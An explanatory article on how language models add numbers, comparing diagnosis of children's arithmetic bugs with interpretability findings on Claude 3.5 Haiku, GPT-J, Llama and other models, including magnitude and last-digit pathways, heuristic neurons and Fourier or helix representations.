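# What language models' addition mistakes reveal about how they add

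## How can a wrong sum be evidence of how a model adds?

A large language model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. These models can add numbers, although nobody programmed an addition procedure into them. Whatever method they use developed during training and is stored somewhere in the model's billions of numerical settings, called weights. Researchers who study weights disagree about what the method is. Some describe a rough estimate of the sum combined with an exact last digit, some a large collection of small rules of thumb, and some a process closer to carrying from column to column. When a company keeps a model's weights private, outsiders have little to go on except its answers. The wrong answers are the useful ones, because any method that works would produce the right answer.

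### Adding from the right, writing from the left

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary, such as a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a run of digits. The split differs between models. Singh and Strouse (2024) found in *Tokenization counts* that Llama 1 and 2 gave every digit its own token, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split a number into chunks of three digits starting from the left, so that 8302080 became 830, 208 and 0.

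In each forward pass, the network runs once over all the tokens so far and produces one new token. That token is added to the text and the network runs again, until the answer is complete. A model with three-digit tokens can therefore write 402 in one pass, while a model with single-digit tokens needs three passes and writes the 4 first.

In schoolbook addition, a child adding 147 and 255 lines up the two numbers, called the operands, and works from right to left. The digits in a column add up to its raw sum, and the raw sum plus any carry from the right is the column sum. When the column sum is 10 or more, the child writes its last digit and carries 1 to the left.

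| | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operand | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Second operand | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Raw sum | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Carry from the right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Column sum | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| Digit written | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The raw sum of the tens column is 9, which is too small to produce a carry by itself. Adding the 1 carried from the units makes it 10, so a carry passes to the hundreds. A carry that passes through one or more columns with a raw sum of 9 is called a cascade. Cascades can be long. In 49,997 + 3, the carry from the units passes through the tens, hundreds and thousands before it raises the 4 in the ten-thousands column to 5, giving 50,000.

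Because of the cascade, the 4 at the front of 402 depends on the digits at the back. 147 + 253 is 400 and 147 + 252 is 399, so a change of one in the last place can alter every digit of the answer. A child adding from the right has dealt with the carries before reaching the hundreds column, but a model that writes its answer one digit per token, without any working, has to produce the hundreds digit first. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) centres its explanation of models' addition errors on this need to anticipate carries, and hypothesizes that models look only one digit ahead.

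### What an outsider can and cannot check

That hypothesis is a claim about an internal mechanism, meaning which intermediate quantities the network computes, where it holds them, and how they combine into the output. It goes beyond any claim about which sums come out right, because a memorised table of all two-digit sums and a procedure that carries would give the same answer to every two-digit sum while working differently.

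Anyone can download an open model's weights, run the network, and record or alter every number inside it. A few terms recur in this work. A neuron is a unit of the network that takes in many numbers and puts out one. A feature is a pattern of activity, often spread over several neurons, that appears when the input or the answer has some recognisable property, such as a sum that ends in 5. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to detect a particular fact from the network's internal activity. Ablation means switching off part of the network to see what goes wrong. Steering means increasing or decreasing a part's activity to see whether the output changes as expected.

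Work on subtraction shows why it matters to look inside a model as well as at its answers. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on problems of the form *a* − *b*. When *b* was larger, the models often wrote the right magnitude but left out the minus sign. Yet probes showed that the networks encoded whether the result should be negative. Someone who saw only the answers would probably have wrongly concluded that the models had failed to work out the sign.

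Outsiders can't inspect the internals of a closed model. They reach it through an API, an interface that accepts a prompt and returns the model's output, so they have to study how it adds by sending it sums and examining its mistakes. They can't even choose the tokens directly. Singh and Strouse could send OpenAI's models only text, so they put commas into the numbers to change how the numbers were split into tokens. Anthropic can inspect Claude's internals, and has described one pathway that estimates the size of a sum and another that works out the last digit, but nobody outside the company can repeat the experiments on Claude itself.

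### Diagnosing children

Teachers have long used children's wrong answers to work out how they add. Suppose a child answers 85 to 36 + 59, when the right answer is 95. In the units column, 6 + 9 makes 15, so the child writes 5 and should carry 1. The child then adds 3 and 5 and writes 8 in the tens column. The obvious diagnosis is that the child dropped the carry.

One wrong answer is weak evidence that a child always drops carries, since the child may have been careless. But a child who does will write 75 for 47 + 38 and 392 for 147 + 255, and will get 21 + 34 right. If the child gives those answers, carelessness becomes hard to believe.

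In the 1970s a group at the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman turned this reasoning into a method. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) starts with a pupil who answered 328 + 917 with 1345 instead of 1245. The pupil carried correctly but never reset the carry, so the 1 carried from the units was added to both the tens and the hundreds. A child who keeps the carry on a finger and forgets to bend the finger back would make this mistake. From this diagnosis, the group predicted that the pupil would answer 1361 and 700 on two further problems. On 147 + 255, the same fault gives 502, while dropping the carry gives 392.

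Another pupil's work looked random to the teacher for much of a school year. Whenever a column needed a carry, the pupil wrote down the carry digit and forgot the units digit. On a word problem that called for 2975 + 1828, the pupil set up the addition properly but answered 3191. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that the pupil had trouble with word problems too.

The group called such faults bugs, after the faults in computer programs. A bug is a small, precisely defined change to the correct procedure. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, set a demanding standard for diagnosing one. The bug must predict which problems the child will get wrong, predict the digits of the wrong answers, and generate the answers to an entire test. They argue that a bug diagnosed this way is unlikely to be random error. They distinguished bugs from slips, in which a child does something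 unintended. The group used diagnostic programs to analyze thousands of children's tests, and by 1980 it rarely found new subtraction bugs.

The method had many problems per child to work with, but it also needed problems that could distinguish one bug from another. Brown, Burton and their colleagues built a game, BUGGY, in which a computer plays a pupil with a hidden bug and teachers try to find it by setting sums. One team saw 17 + 5 = 13 and decided that the pupil was adding the carry back into the column it came from, so 7 + 5 = 12 became 1 + 2 = 3 and the tens digit stayed at 1. Their next problems resembled the first, and the answers fit this rule. Then the program tested them on 21 + 39. Their rule gives 51, but the simulated pupil's answer was 15. The pupil was adding up all the digits regardless of column, 2 + 1 + 3 + 9, which also gives 13 for 17 + 5.

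A case from subtraction shows how narrow such a coincidence can be. A pupil the report calls Max never borrows, and takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column, so Max answers 253 to 437 − 284. The instructor thinks Max borrowed for the tens column and forgot to take 1 from the hundreds, which would also give 253. In the tens column the instructor's version gives 13 − 8 and Max's gives 8 − 3, and these are equal only because 8 and 3 differ by 5. With 437 − 264, forgetting to take 1 from the hundreds would give 273 and Max's rule would give 233, so this one problem would have shown which explanation was right. Drawing on cases like this, Brown and colleagues advise holding at least two hypotheses at once and choosing problems for which they predict different answers.

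Sometimes no sum can distinguish two bugs. One child might add each column without carrying and then write the number of carries at the front of the answer. Another might place each carry to the left of the next digit in the top number, so that the 3 in 36 becomes 13. Both write 185 for 36 + 59. The 1977 report treats bugs like these as logically equivalent, meaning that they give the same answer to every sum, so answers alone can't show which one a child has.

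### Stability

Predicting a child's next answer also requires the child to keep making the same mistake. *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (VanLehn, 1987) reports that pupils who had the same bug throughout a test often had it again two days later, and some still had it after six months. In one study, 49% of third graders had a stable subtraction bug and 19% had no bug. The figures were 27% and 39% for fourth graders, and 13% and 60% for fifth graders. The rest, roughly a third of the third and fourth graders and about a quarter of the fifth graders, were in neither group.

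Brown and VanLehn proposed that some children have no stable bug because they improvise when they reach a step that seems impossible, such as taking 1 from 0, and may improvise differently next time. They predicted that a child would switch between bugs, but only between bugs that were alternative ways around the same obstacle. VanLehn later found this, and prints one pupil's test in which the pupil handles the same borrowing difficulty in three ways, one of them correct. Unstable errors can therefore be systematic, but recognizing the pattern takes a theory of what produces them.

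The method also depended on the children having all been taught roughly the same procedure, and on the researchers knowing what it was. The researchers could write it down, break it into parts, and swap in faulty versions of each part. They knew this limited what they could find. If their description of addition left out copying down the problem, they could never diagnose a pupil who writes 9s and later misreads them as 7s. Later work depends less on hand-written lists of faults. Feldman, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics*, built a system that infers from a pupil's answers how the pupil is wrongly combining basic skills, though it still needs some set of skills to start from.

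### From children to models

Some of this carries over very well to language models. A model can answer thousands of sums, and a researcher can repeat any of them to see whether the mistake comes back. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 sums of numbers with seven to nine digits. When the answer had more digits than either number, the model almost always failed, getting the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. They note that cognitive scientists often take such stereotyped errors as a sign of systematic processing, and they read the pattern as a hint that the model uses some underlying algorithm rather than loosely matching sums it saw in training. That seems fair, though the pattern doesn't show which algorithm the model uses.

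Other researchers have used mistakes to infer more about what happens inside the network. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave several small models 16,991 multiplication problems. Small Qwen models tended to get the lower-order digits wrong but their parity (whether they are odd or even) right. They infer that the models track a digit's parity more robustly than the digit itself. This resembles diagnosing a dropped carry from a wrong sum, except that nobody taught Qwen a procedure with a separate parity step, so there is no textbook method to check the inference against.

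That gap leaves room for quite different explanations. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) lists two from earlier work: models match patterns where they should follow an algorithm, and their tokens split numbers badly. It then proposes that when a task contains many similar tokens, models fail to direct their attention precisely. A child's 85 has only a few likely causes because we know how the child was supposed to add, but there is no agreed starting point for explaining a model's error.

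Suppose a model writes 85 for 36 + 59. (Large models seldom get a sum this short wrong, but the same reasoning applies to long ones.) It may have added column by column and lost the carry, like the child. Or it may not use carries at all. One part of the network may have correctly computed that the sum ends in 5, while another estimated the sum at about 88, and the nearest number to 88 that ends in 5 is 85.

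## How does Anthropic say Claude adds, and what is the evidence?

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says that Claude adds by combining a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit. It made the claim on 27 March 2025 in two long papers and a public summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. According to the summary, Claude might instead have looked up the answer in a huge memorised table or added column by column, as children learn to do at school.

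*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the research method and uses addition as one of its main examples. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) develops the example further. The Claude model in both papers is Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Other versions of Claude may add differently.

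### A simplified copy of the network

Claude is a transformer, a network in which attention layers move information from one token to another and layers of neurons process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues found individual neurons hard to interpret, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. So they trained a stand-in for the neurons, made of 30 million features, to reproduce the neurons' output at every layer with only a few features active at a time. On average, about 235 are active at each token.

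The stand-in replaces only the neurons. For attention, the researchers recorded where the original network moved information from while it processed a prompt, and reused that record. They also added a correction wherever the stand-in's output differed from the original's. With these corrections, the stand-in gives exactly the same answer as Claude on that prompt.

Next they calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the activity of each later feature. They drew the results as an attribution graph, a diagram in which dots represent features and arrows represent influences. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers removed the features with little influence on the answer. This typically removed nine in ten of the dots and lost about 20% of the explanation. They then grouped the remaining features by hand and labeled each group, for example "the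 sum ends in 5".

### Adding 36 and 59

The prompt was "calc: 36+59=". (Claude doesn't need the "calc:", but a smaller 18-layer research model in the same study does much better with it.) The answer, 95, is a single token, so the network has to settle both digits in one forward pass. The graph contains these steps:

1. At the tokens 36 and 59, early features register each number in several ways: its last digit, its approximate size, and the number itself.
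2. Attention moves this information to the "=" token. There, features for adding a particular kind of number become active, such as "add something near 57" and "add something ending in 9".
3. Lookup features respond to a combination of the two operands. One is for adding something near 36 to something near 60. Another is for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9.
4. The lookup features activate features for the sum. The rough one leads to "the sum is near 92" and the exact one to "the sum ends in 5".
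5. Together, these produce 95.

The features that represent approximate sizes form the magnitude pathway, and those that represent final digits form the last-digit pathway. Ameisen and colleagues split the magnitude pathway further into a low-precision route and a moderate-precision one, which the public summary merges. Each size label gives only the rough centre of a range, which is why the labels 36 and 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92 rather than 96.

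The network gives every possible next token a score and combines the features by adding up their effects on it. Each feature raises some scores and lowers others. A feature for sums that end in 5 raises the scores of 5, 15, 25 and so on. A feature for sums near 92 raises the scores of the numbers around 92. Only 95 gets a large boost from both. Since the other numbers that end in 5 are at least 10 away, the estimate can be several units off and still pick out 95.

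On Anthropic's account, Claude gets the 9 in 95 from an estimate that the whole sum is somewhere in the low nineties. It doesn't carry a 1 from the units to the tens, as a child does when adding 3 + 5 + 1 to get the 9.

### Checking the labels on 10,000 sums

There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers between 0 and 99, so the researchers could check their labels by running every sum and recording how active each feature was at the "=" token. They plotted the results on a grid, with the first number along one axis and the second along the other, and called this an operand plot.

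A feature that depends only on the size of one number appears as a straight band across the grid. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, because 40 + 52, 41 + 51 and 42 + 50 lie on a diagonal. A feature for sums ending in 5 appears as thin parallel diagonals, ten apart. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 appears as a lattice of points, because it is active when one operand ends in 6 and the other in 9, which is true of 200 of the 10,000 sums.

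An operand plot completely describes a feature's behaviour on two-digit sums. When Ameisen and colleagues instead labelled features using only examples of ordinary text, they made numerous mistakes. For instance, they mistook the 6-and-9 feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature because of the numbers that came next in the text. The sum 17 + 28 distinguishes the two, since it ends in 5 but involves no 6 or 9.

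The graph for 36 + 59 covers only one sum, but the researchers also looked at how features connect across all these sums. They found the same order throughout, with features for the operands feeding lookup features, which feed features for the sum. Features for sums ending in 5 receive input from the 6-and-9 feature, the 7-and-8 feature and others like them. Some features also affect the answer without going through the rest of the chain.

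The models' addition is more complicated than two pathways. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent on two-digit sums. Some promoted numbers that start with 9 or with 95, and one promoted "simple" numbers, mainly small ones and multiples of 100, and a few others such as 360. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last layers. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the models use several intermediate heuristics rather than a step-by-step procedure that produces a single confident answer.

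### Why the network needs a lookup step

It may seem that a feature could go straight from the two operands to "the sum is 5". Ameisen and colleagues prove that it can't, because of how a feature works. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. Suppose that the first operand *a* contributes *u*(*a*), the second operand *b* contributes *v*(*b*), and *c* is a constant. The total is

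*f*(*a*, *b*) = *u*(*a*) + *v*(*b*) + *c*

and the feature is active when this is positive. A general "sum is 5" feature has to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *u*(1) + *v*(4) + *u*(2) + *v*(3) + 2*c* = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4).

If both terms on the left are positive, the two on the right have a positive sum, so at least one of them is positive. The feature would therefore also be active for 1 + 3, which is 4, or for 2 + 4, which is 6. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

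A feature can, however, detect one pair of endings. Suppose a first number ending in 6 contributes 1, a second number ending in 9 contributes 1, any other ending contributes 0, and *c* is −1.5. The total is then 0.5 when both endings are present and −0.5 when only one is. A later feature for "the sum ends in 5" can collect the output of every lookup feature whose pair has a sum ending in 5. In effect the network has memorised a small addition table, which Lindsey and colleagues compare to the one-digit sums that many people know by heart.

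This argument doesn't depend on anyone's labels, so it is among the firmer parts of the account. It shows that the network needs an intermediate step between the operands and a general feature for their sum. It doesn't show that this step has to be organised by last digit and rough size; the evidence for that organisation comes from the operand plots.

### Damaging one pathway at a time

An attribution graph describes the copy, so the researchers had to check it against the original network. They couldn't learn from Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistakes, because it got 100% of these two-digit sums right. The 18-layer model got 98.6% right, with about 140 wrong answers in 10,000. Its features were less precise than Claude's, and Ameisen and colleagues suggest this may be why it did worse.

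To get mistakes out of Claude, they damaged it. They took one group of features at a time and reversed it, so that features that had been pushing with a certain strength pushed equally hard in the opposite direction. These are the results for 36 + 59:

| Features reversed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Last digit of 36 | The last-digit pathway collapses, "near 92" mostly survives, and the answer is 98 |
| Last digit of 59 | The last-digit pathway collapses, "near 92" mostly survives, and the answer is 91 |
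| Approximate size of either operand | The magnitude pathway weakens and the last-digit pathway is unaffected |
| 6-and-9 lookup | The answer spreads over a range of about 5 |
| "The sum ends in 95" | The answer spreads over a wider range |

The 98 is striking because 9 + 9 ends in 8, as if Claude had lost the 6 and added the 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, losing the 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 is 12. But Claude answered 91, and Ameisen and colleagues warn readers to take "such numerology" with a grain of salt. The two experiments are good evidence that these features control the last digit, but poor evidence for any rule about which digit appears when the features fail.

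If an unmodified Claude had answered 98 to 36 + 59, an outsider couldn't have told why from the answer alone. The magnitude pathway might have worked while the last-digit pathway slipped, or Claude might have misread 36 as 39 and then carried as a child does, since 39 + 59 is also 98. The researchers could distinguish these explanations because they knew which features they had reversed and could watch the others. The "near 92" estimate survived when the last-digit features collapsed, which a column-by-column method gives no reason to expect.

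The lookup experiment gives a rough idea of how precise the estimate is. With the 6-and-9 feature working against the right answer, what remained narrowed the sum down to about five numbers. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so an estimate this precise is enough to choose between them.

Evidence from damaging the network also has drawbacks. A feature is normally either active or at zero, so reversing one puts the network into a state that no prompt would produce. The researchers reversed features because switching them off often changed the answer too little. They suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism. They also typically chose the layers where an intervention had the largest effect.

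With attention held fixed, reversing a feature almost has to weaken the features it feeds directly, because the graph's arrows come from those same connections. Effects further along the chain are more informative, and Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's output. By that standard, the answers 98 and 91 matter more than the weakened features in between. Neither answer shows which pathway would fail first in an undamaged network, or how often.

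### The same feature in tables and citations

Lindsey and colleagues found that the 6-and-9 feature also became active in a wide range of texts other than arithmetic problems, where a memorised answer to "36+59" would be useless. One was a table of astronomical observations in which Claude had to predict the minute at which an observation ended. The observation had started at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so Claude predicted 45. Another was a business table in which costs rose by about $9,000 a row, from $26,880 to $35,820.

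The most elaborate case was a citation of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume 36 appeared in 1995. If a journal publishes one volume a year, adding the volume number to the year before its first volume gives the year of publication, here 1959 + 36 = 1995. The graph for this citation contained five features that also appear in the graphs for plain sums, as well as features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years that end in 0.

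The citation allowed a cleaner experiment than the reversals because Lindsey and colleagues put in a specific alternative. They replaced the 6-and-9 lookup feature with the 9-and-9 one, which by their account should make the year end in 8. Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

Claude can also use a sum without writing it down. It correctly completed the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards answering 9, while features that respond to the type of expression led later layers to use the 9 in the multiplication. Lindsey and colleagues think that, in general, the same lookup features may do the basic calculation while other features determine how the network uses the result. They don't know how Claude works out that a gap in a table calls for addition, or which numbers to add.

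### Claude's explanation of its own answer

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got the answer, Claude replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3 + 5 + 1 to make 9. The researchers also traced how Claude produced the 95 in this exchange, and found the same kinds of features as when the prompt was just the sum.

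Anthropic concludes that Claude can add but lacks "metacognitive" insight into how it does so, because it learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people wrote in its training text. It learned to add through training that rewarded right answers, and no text described the method it ended up using.

This conclusion is only as reliable as the graph. If Claude also carries in some part of the network that the graph misses, its explanation could be partly right. But Claude could have written the same explanation from the operands and the answer alone, so someone who has only the API should not treat it as evidence of how Claude adds.

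In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) later tested whether Claude can report on its internal states. Lindsey added the pattern of activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to the network and asked whether Claude noticed anything. The best models tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under suitable settings. So accurate reports are possible, but Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and gives models' accounts of their own calculations as an example of reports that can be wrong.

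### Gaps in the evidence

The 30 million features reproduce the output of Claude's neurons with a normalised error of 21.7%, which loosely means that about a fifth of that output is missing or wrong. Corrections fill the gap so that the copy's answer matches Claude's, but nobody can interpret them, and Ameisen and colleagues call the unobserved part of the network "dark matter". The copy might also reach the right output by a different route than Claude does. When the researchers disturbed both in the same way, they responded similarly one layer later, but their responses diverged after that.

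Another limitation is that the researchers reused Claude's attention, so a graph can show what information reached the "=" token but not why the network fetched it. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph left out how Claude had determined which option was correct. This may matter little for 36 + 59, where there are only two short numbers to fetch. In a long sum, the network has to fetch the right digits from the right columns, and a graph wouldn't explain why it failed to.

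People chose the groups and labels, and Lindsey and colleagues fixed both before measuring the effects of their interventions, which guards against fitting the labels to the results. Still, the two pathways don't seem to emerge unless someone knows what to look for. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes using language models to do the grouping and labelling on about 200 addition prompts. Of the 1,885 groups, 65% had labels that named something in the text, such as a digit or the plus sign, and only 12 had labels that named an arithmetic mechanism. The paper attributes this to the coarseness of the labels and accepts Anthropic's account.

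Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the cases they publish are the successes. They regard these cases as proof that a mechanism operates in some contexts, but not necessarily in others.

Outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's experiments on Claude, but they can explore the graphs it has published and check the method on other models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have reproduced and extended the method. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that the kinds of addition features described in *Circuit Tracing* also appear in an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. These results make Anthropic's account of Claude more believable but don't test it directly. The mistakes that outsiders could use to test it come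 from sums much longer than the two-digit ones Anthropic traced.

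## What have researchers found inside open models that add?

Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's experiments on Claude, but several groups have run their own experiments on open models, and their descriptions of how these models add differ a good deal. One group describes thousands of neurons that each follow a rule of thumb, and another describes a trigonometric method. Both groups say their description fits GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion weights.

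### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that models do arithmetic neither by a general procedure nor from memory. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and the 8-billion- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3. Every operand and answer was a single token. Their running example is 226 − 68 = 158.

The researchers first used a technique called activation patching to find which parts of the network matter for arithmetic. They ran the model on "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38, and recorded the activity of every part. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158, and replaced the activity of one part, such as one layer of neurons, with the activity recorded from the first problem. If that part matters, 38 becomes more likely and 158 less likely. They did this for each part at each token, with 100 problems for each of the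 four operations.

In Llama 3 8B, the layers of neurons mattered most for addition, and six attention heads, the units that make up attention layers, were enough. The three most general heads each copy one token (the first number, the operation sign or the second number) to the "=" token, where neurons in the second half of the network produce the answer. A probe could read the answer there reliably only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

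A circuit is the set of parts that together perform a task. Nikankin and colleagues tested theirs by setting everything outside it to its average value over all arithmetic problems, so the rest of the network carried no information about the specific problem. The circuit kept 96% of the model's performance on average, and 97% for addition. They measured performance as the score of the right answer relative to the highest-scoring token, so the circuit alone doesn't necessarily get 96% of problems right.

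Within each of the later layers, 200 neurons (about 1.5% of the layer) were enough. The researchers made a plot of each one, much like Anthropic's operand plots, and saw recognisable patterns:

| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | Active when the result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | Active when an operand leaves 2 on division by 5 |
| Digit pattern | Active when the result has a 6 in the tens place |
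| Equal operands | Active when both operands are the same |

An active neuron slightly raises the scores of certain answers. In 226 − 68, the first neuron in the table raises the scores of 158 and its neighbours, while neurons that follow other rules raise the scores of 158 and different numbers. The right answer gets the highest score because it receives the most small increases. Neurons that depend on only one operand mostly supply information to later neurons. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a bag of heuristics because the rules are independent and come in no particular order.

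To label neurons automatically, the researchers compared the problems that a rule covers with the problems on which a neuron contributes most. If at least 60% matched, they gave the neuron that rule's label. This labelled 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation. The threshold is fairly low, since up to 40% of the problems on which a neuron contributes most can fall outside its rule.

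Two knockout experiments tested whether the labels describe what the neurons do. In the first, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule and tested the model on 100 problems that the rule covers and 100 that it doesn't. The model had previously got all of these problems right. For most rules, accuracy fell further on the covered problems, but the average fall was only 29 points from a starting accuracy of 95%. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons for the small drop. Neurons sometimes stay inactive on problems that their rule covers, and several rules support every answer, so the others can make up for a missing one.

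In the second experiment, the researchers therefore started with an arithmetic problem, listed every rule that applied to it, and switched off the neurons that fitted those rules best. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. They repeated the experiment on copies of Pythia-6.9B saved at different stages of training. At every stage, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. They take this as evidence that the rules were the model's main mechanism from early in training and didn't replace some other method.

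They also examined why Llama 3 8B sometimes fails. One possible explanation was that too few rules cover some problems. Another was that enough rules cover them, but the neurons respond unreliably or support the right answer too weakly. They compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The failed problems had more matching neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. Those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer, which fits the second.

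This evidence is thin, with only 100 problems and a small difference. The researchers also measured support only for the right answer, but the model gives a wrong answer when that answer scores higher than the right one. Their analysis offers a reason why the model fails but doesn't predict which wrong number it will write.

### Numbers as waves

Some of the rules in the bag involve remainders, and another line of research focuses on these. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) worked mainly on GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. They trained it further on adding numbers up to 260, until it got 99.74% of new sums right.

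One of their prompts was "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:". At each layer, they computed what the model would answer if the network stopped there. Between layers 20 and 30, these early answers were rarely exact but often within 10 of the right one. They then looked at what each layer adds to the scores of the possible answers. Most layers of neurons favoured numbers near 108, the correct sum. Some also favoured numbers at regular intervals. The neurons in layer 33 raised the score of every even number, and those in layer 45 favoured numbers ten apart.

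A pattern that repeats at regular intervals can be described as a wave, and its period is the distance from one peak to the next. Fourier analysis is the standard method for splitting a complicated pattern into waves, which is why these patterns are called Fourier features. In GPT-2-XL, the short waves that stood out had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and there were also long waves with periods of up to 520. For 15 + 93, the sum of just five waves peaked at 108, the correct answer.

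The long waves pick out the right region, and the short waves pick out the answer within it. Zhou and colleagues call these jobs approximation and classification. A wave with a period of 520 changes so gradually that it hardly distinguishes 108 from 107 or 109. A wave with a period of 2 separates 108 from both neighbours, but has the same value at 8, 108 and 508. Zhou and colleagues published these findings nine months before Anthropic's similar account of magnitude and last-digit pathways.

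They then filtered waves out of the network and measured how many sums it still got right:

| Removed from | Long waves | Short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of neurons | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Attention layers | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

In this model, the estimate of size comes almost entirely from neurons, and attention layers do more of the work on remainders.

The short waves come from training on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network from scratch on only sums, it reached 94.4% accuracy and had no prominent short waves. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 54% from scratch. But when they gave it the stored forms of the number tokens from a model already trained on text, and kept those fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs. The stored forms already contained the waves, so the rest of the network only had to learn to use them.

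Nikankin and colleagues object that these findings come from a model with special training in arithmetic. That training may have affected details such as which layers do what, but the waves also appear in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, which Zhou and colleagues prompted with four worked examples and did not train further.

### Adding angles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) proposed a complete method by which models add. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

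A wave that repeats every 10 numbers can be pictured as a circle with ten equally spaced places, where 6, 16 and 26 share a place. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number by its position on several circles at once, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and by its distance along a straight line. They call the whole shape a generalised helix, because a circle stretched along a line makes a helix, like a spiral staircase.

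The helix describes a number with nine values, two for each circle and one for the line. To check whether the network relies on it, researchers replaced the network's activity for the first operand with the helix version. This restored the right answer almost as well as the original activity did. Removing the helix from GPT-J's activity did about as much harm as removing all the activity at that point.

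On circles, addition becomes turning. Take 36 + 59 on the circle with period 10:

1. A full circle is 360 degrees, so each unit is a turn of 36 degrees.
2. The number 36 is at 36 × 36 = 1,296 degrees, which is three full turns and 216 degrees.
3. The number 59 is at 59 × 36 = 2,124 degrees, which is five full turns and 324 degrees.
4. Adding the two positions gives 216 + 324 = 540 degrees, which is one full turn and 180 degrees.
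5. Since 180 ÷ 36 = 5, the sum ends in 5.

Full turns disappear, and the tens disappear with them, so there is nothing to carry. The same sum on all four circles looks like this:

| Period | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | 1 |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | 0 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

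The other circles are still useful even though the last one gives 95 directly. Neighbouring numbers on the last circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error turns 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle with period 2, 95 is on the opposite side from both 94 and 96.

A network doesn't store angles as such. It stores the two coordinates of a point on the circle, the cosine and sine of its angle. Adding two angles then requires a pair of school formulas:

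cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For the period-10 circle, α is 216° and β is 324°, so cos α = −0.81, sin α = −0.59, cos β = 0.81 and sin β = −0.59. After rounding, the first formula gives −1 and the second gives 0, and the point (−1, 0) is at 180°.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier research on tiny networks trained to add remainders. They found that in GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for the two operands to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for possible answers. GPT-J still answered 80% of the test sums correctly when all but about 1% of its neurons were fixed at their average values.

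The researchers found the operands' helices going in and the sum's helix coming out, but not where the network carries out the trigonometric formulas. Tiny networks can get from the same inputs to the same output by a different calculation, called the Pizza algorithm. So there is strong evidence that GPT-J stores numbers on circles, but the claim that it adds them by the Clock formulas is still partly a hypothesis. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sum's helix explained less of the network's behaviour than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified method.

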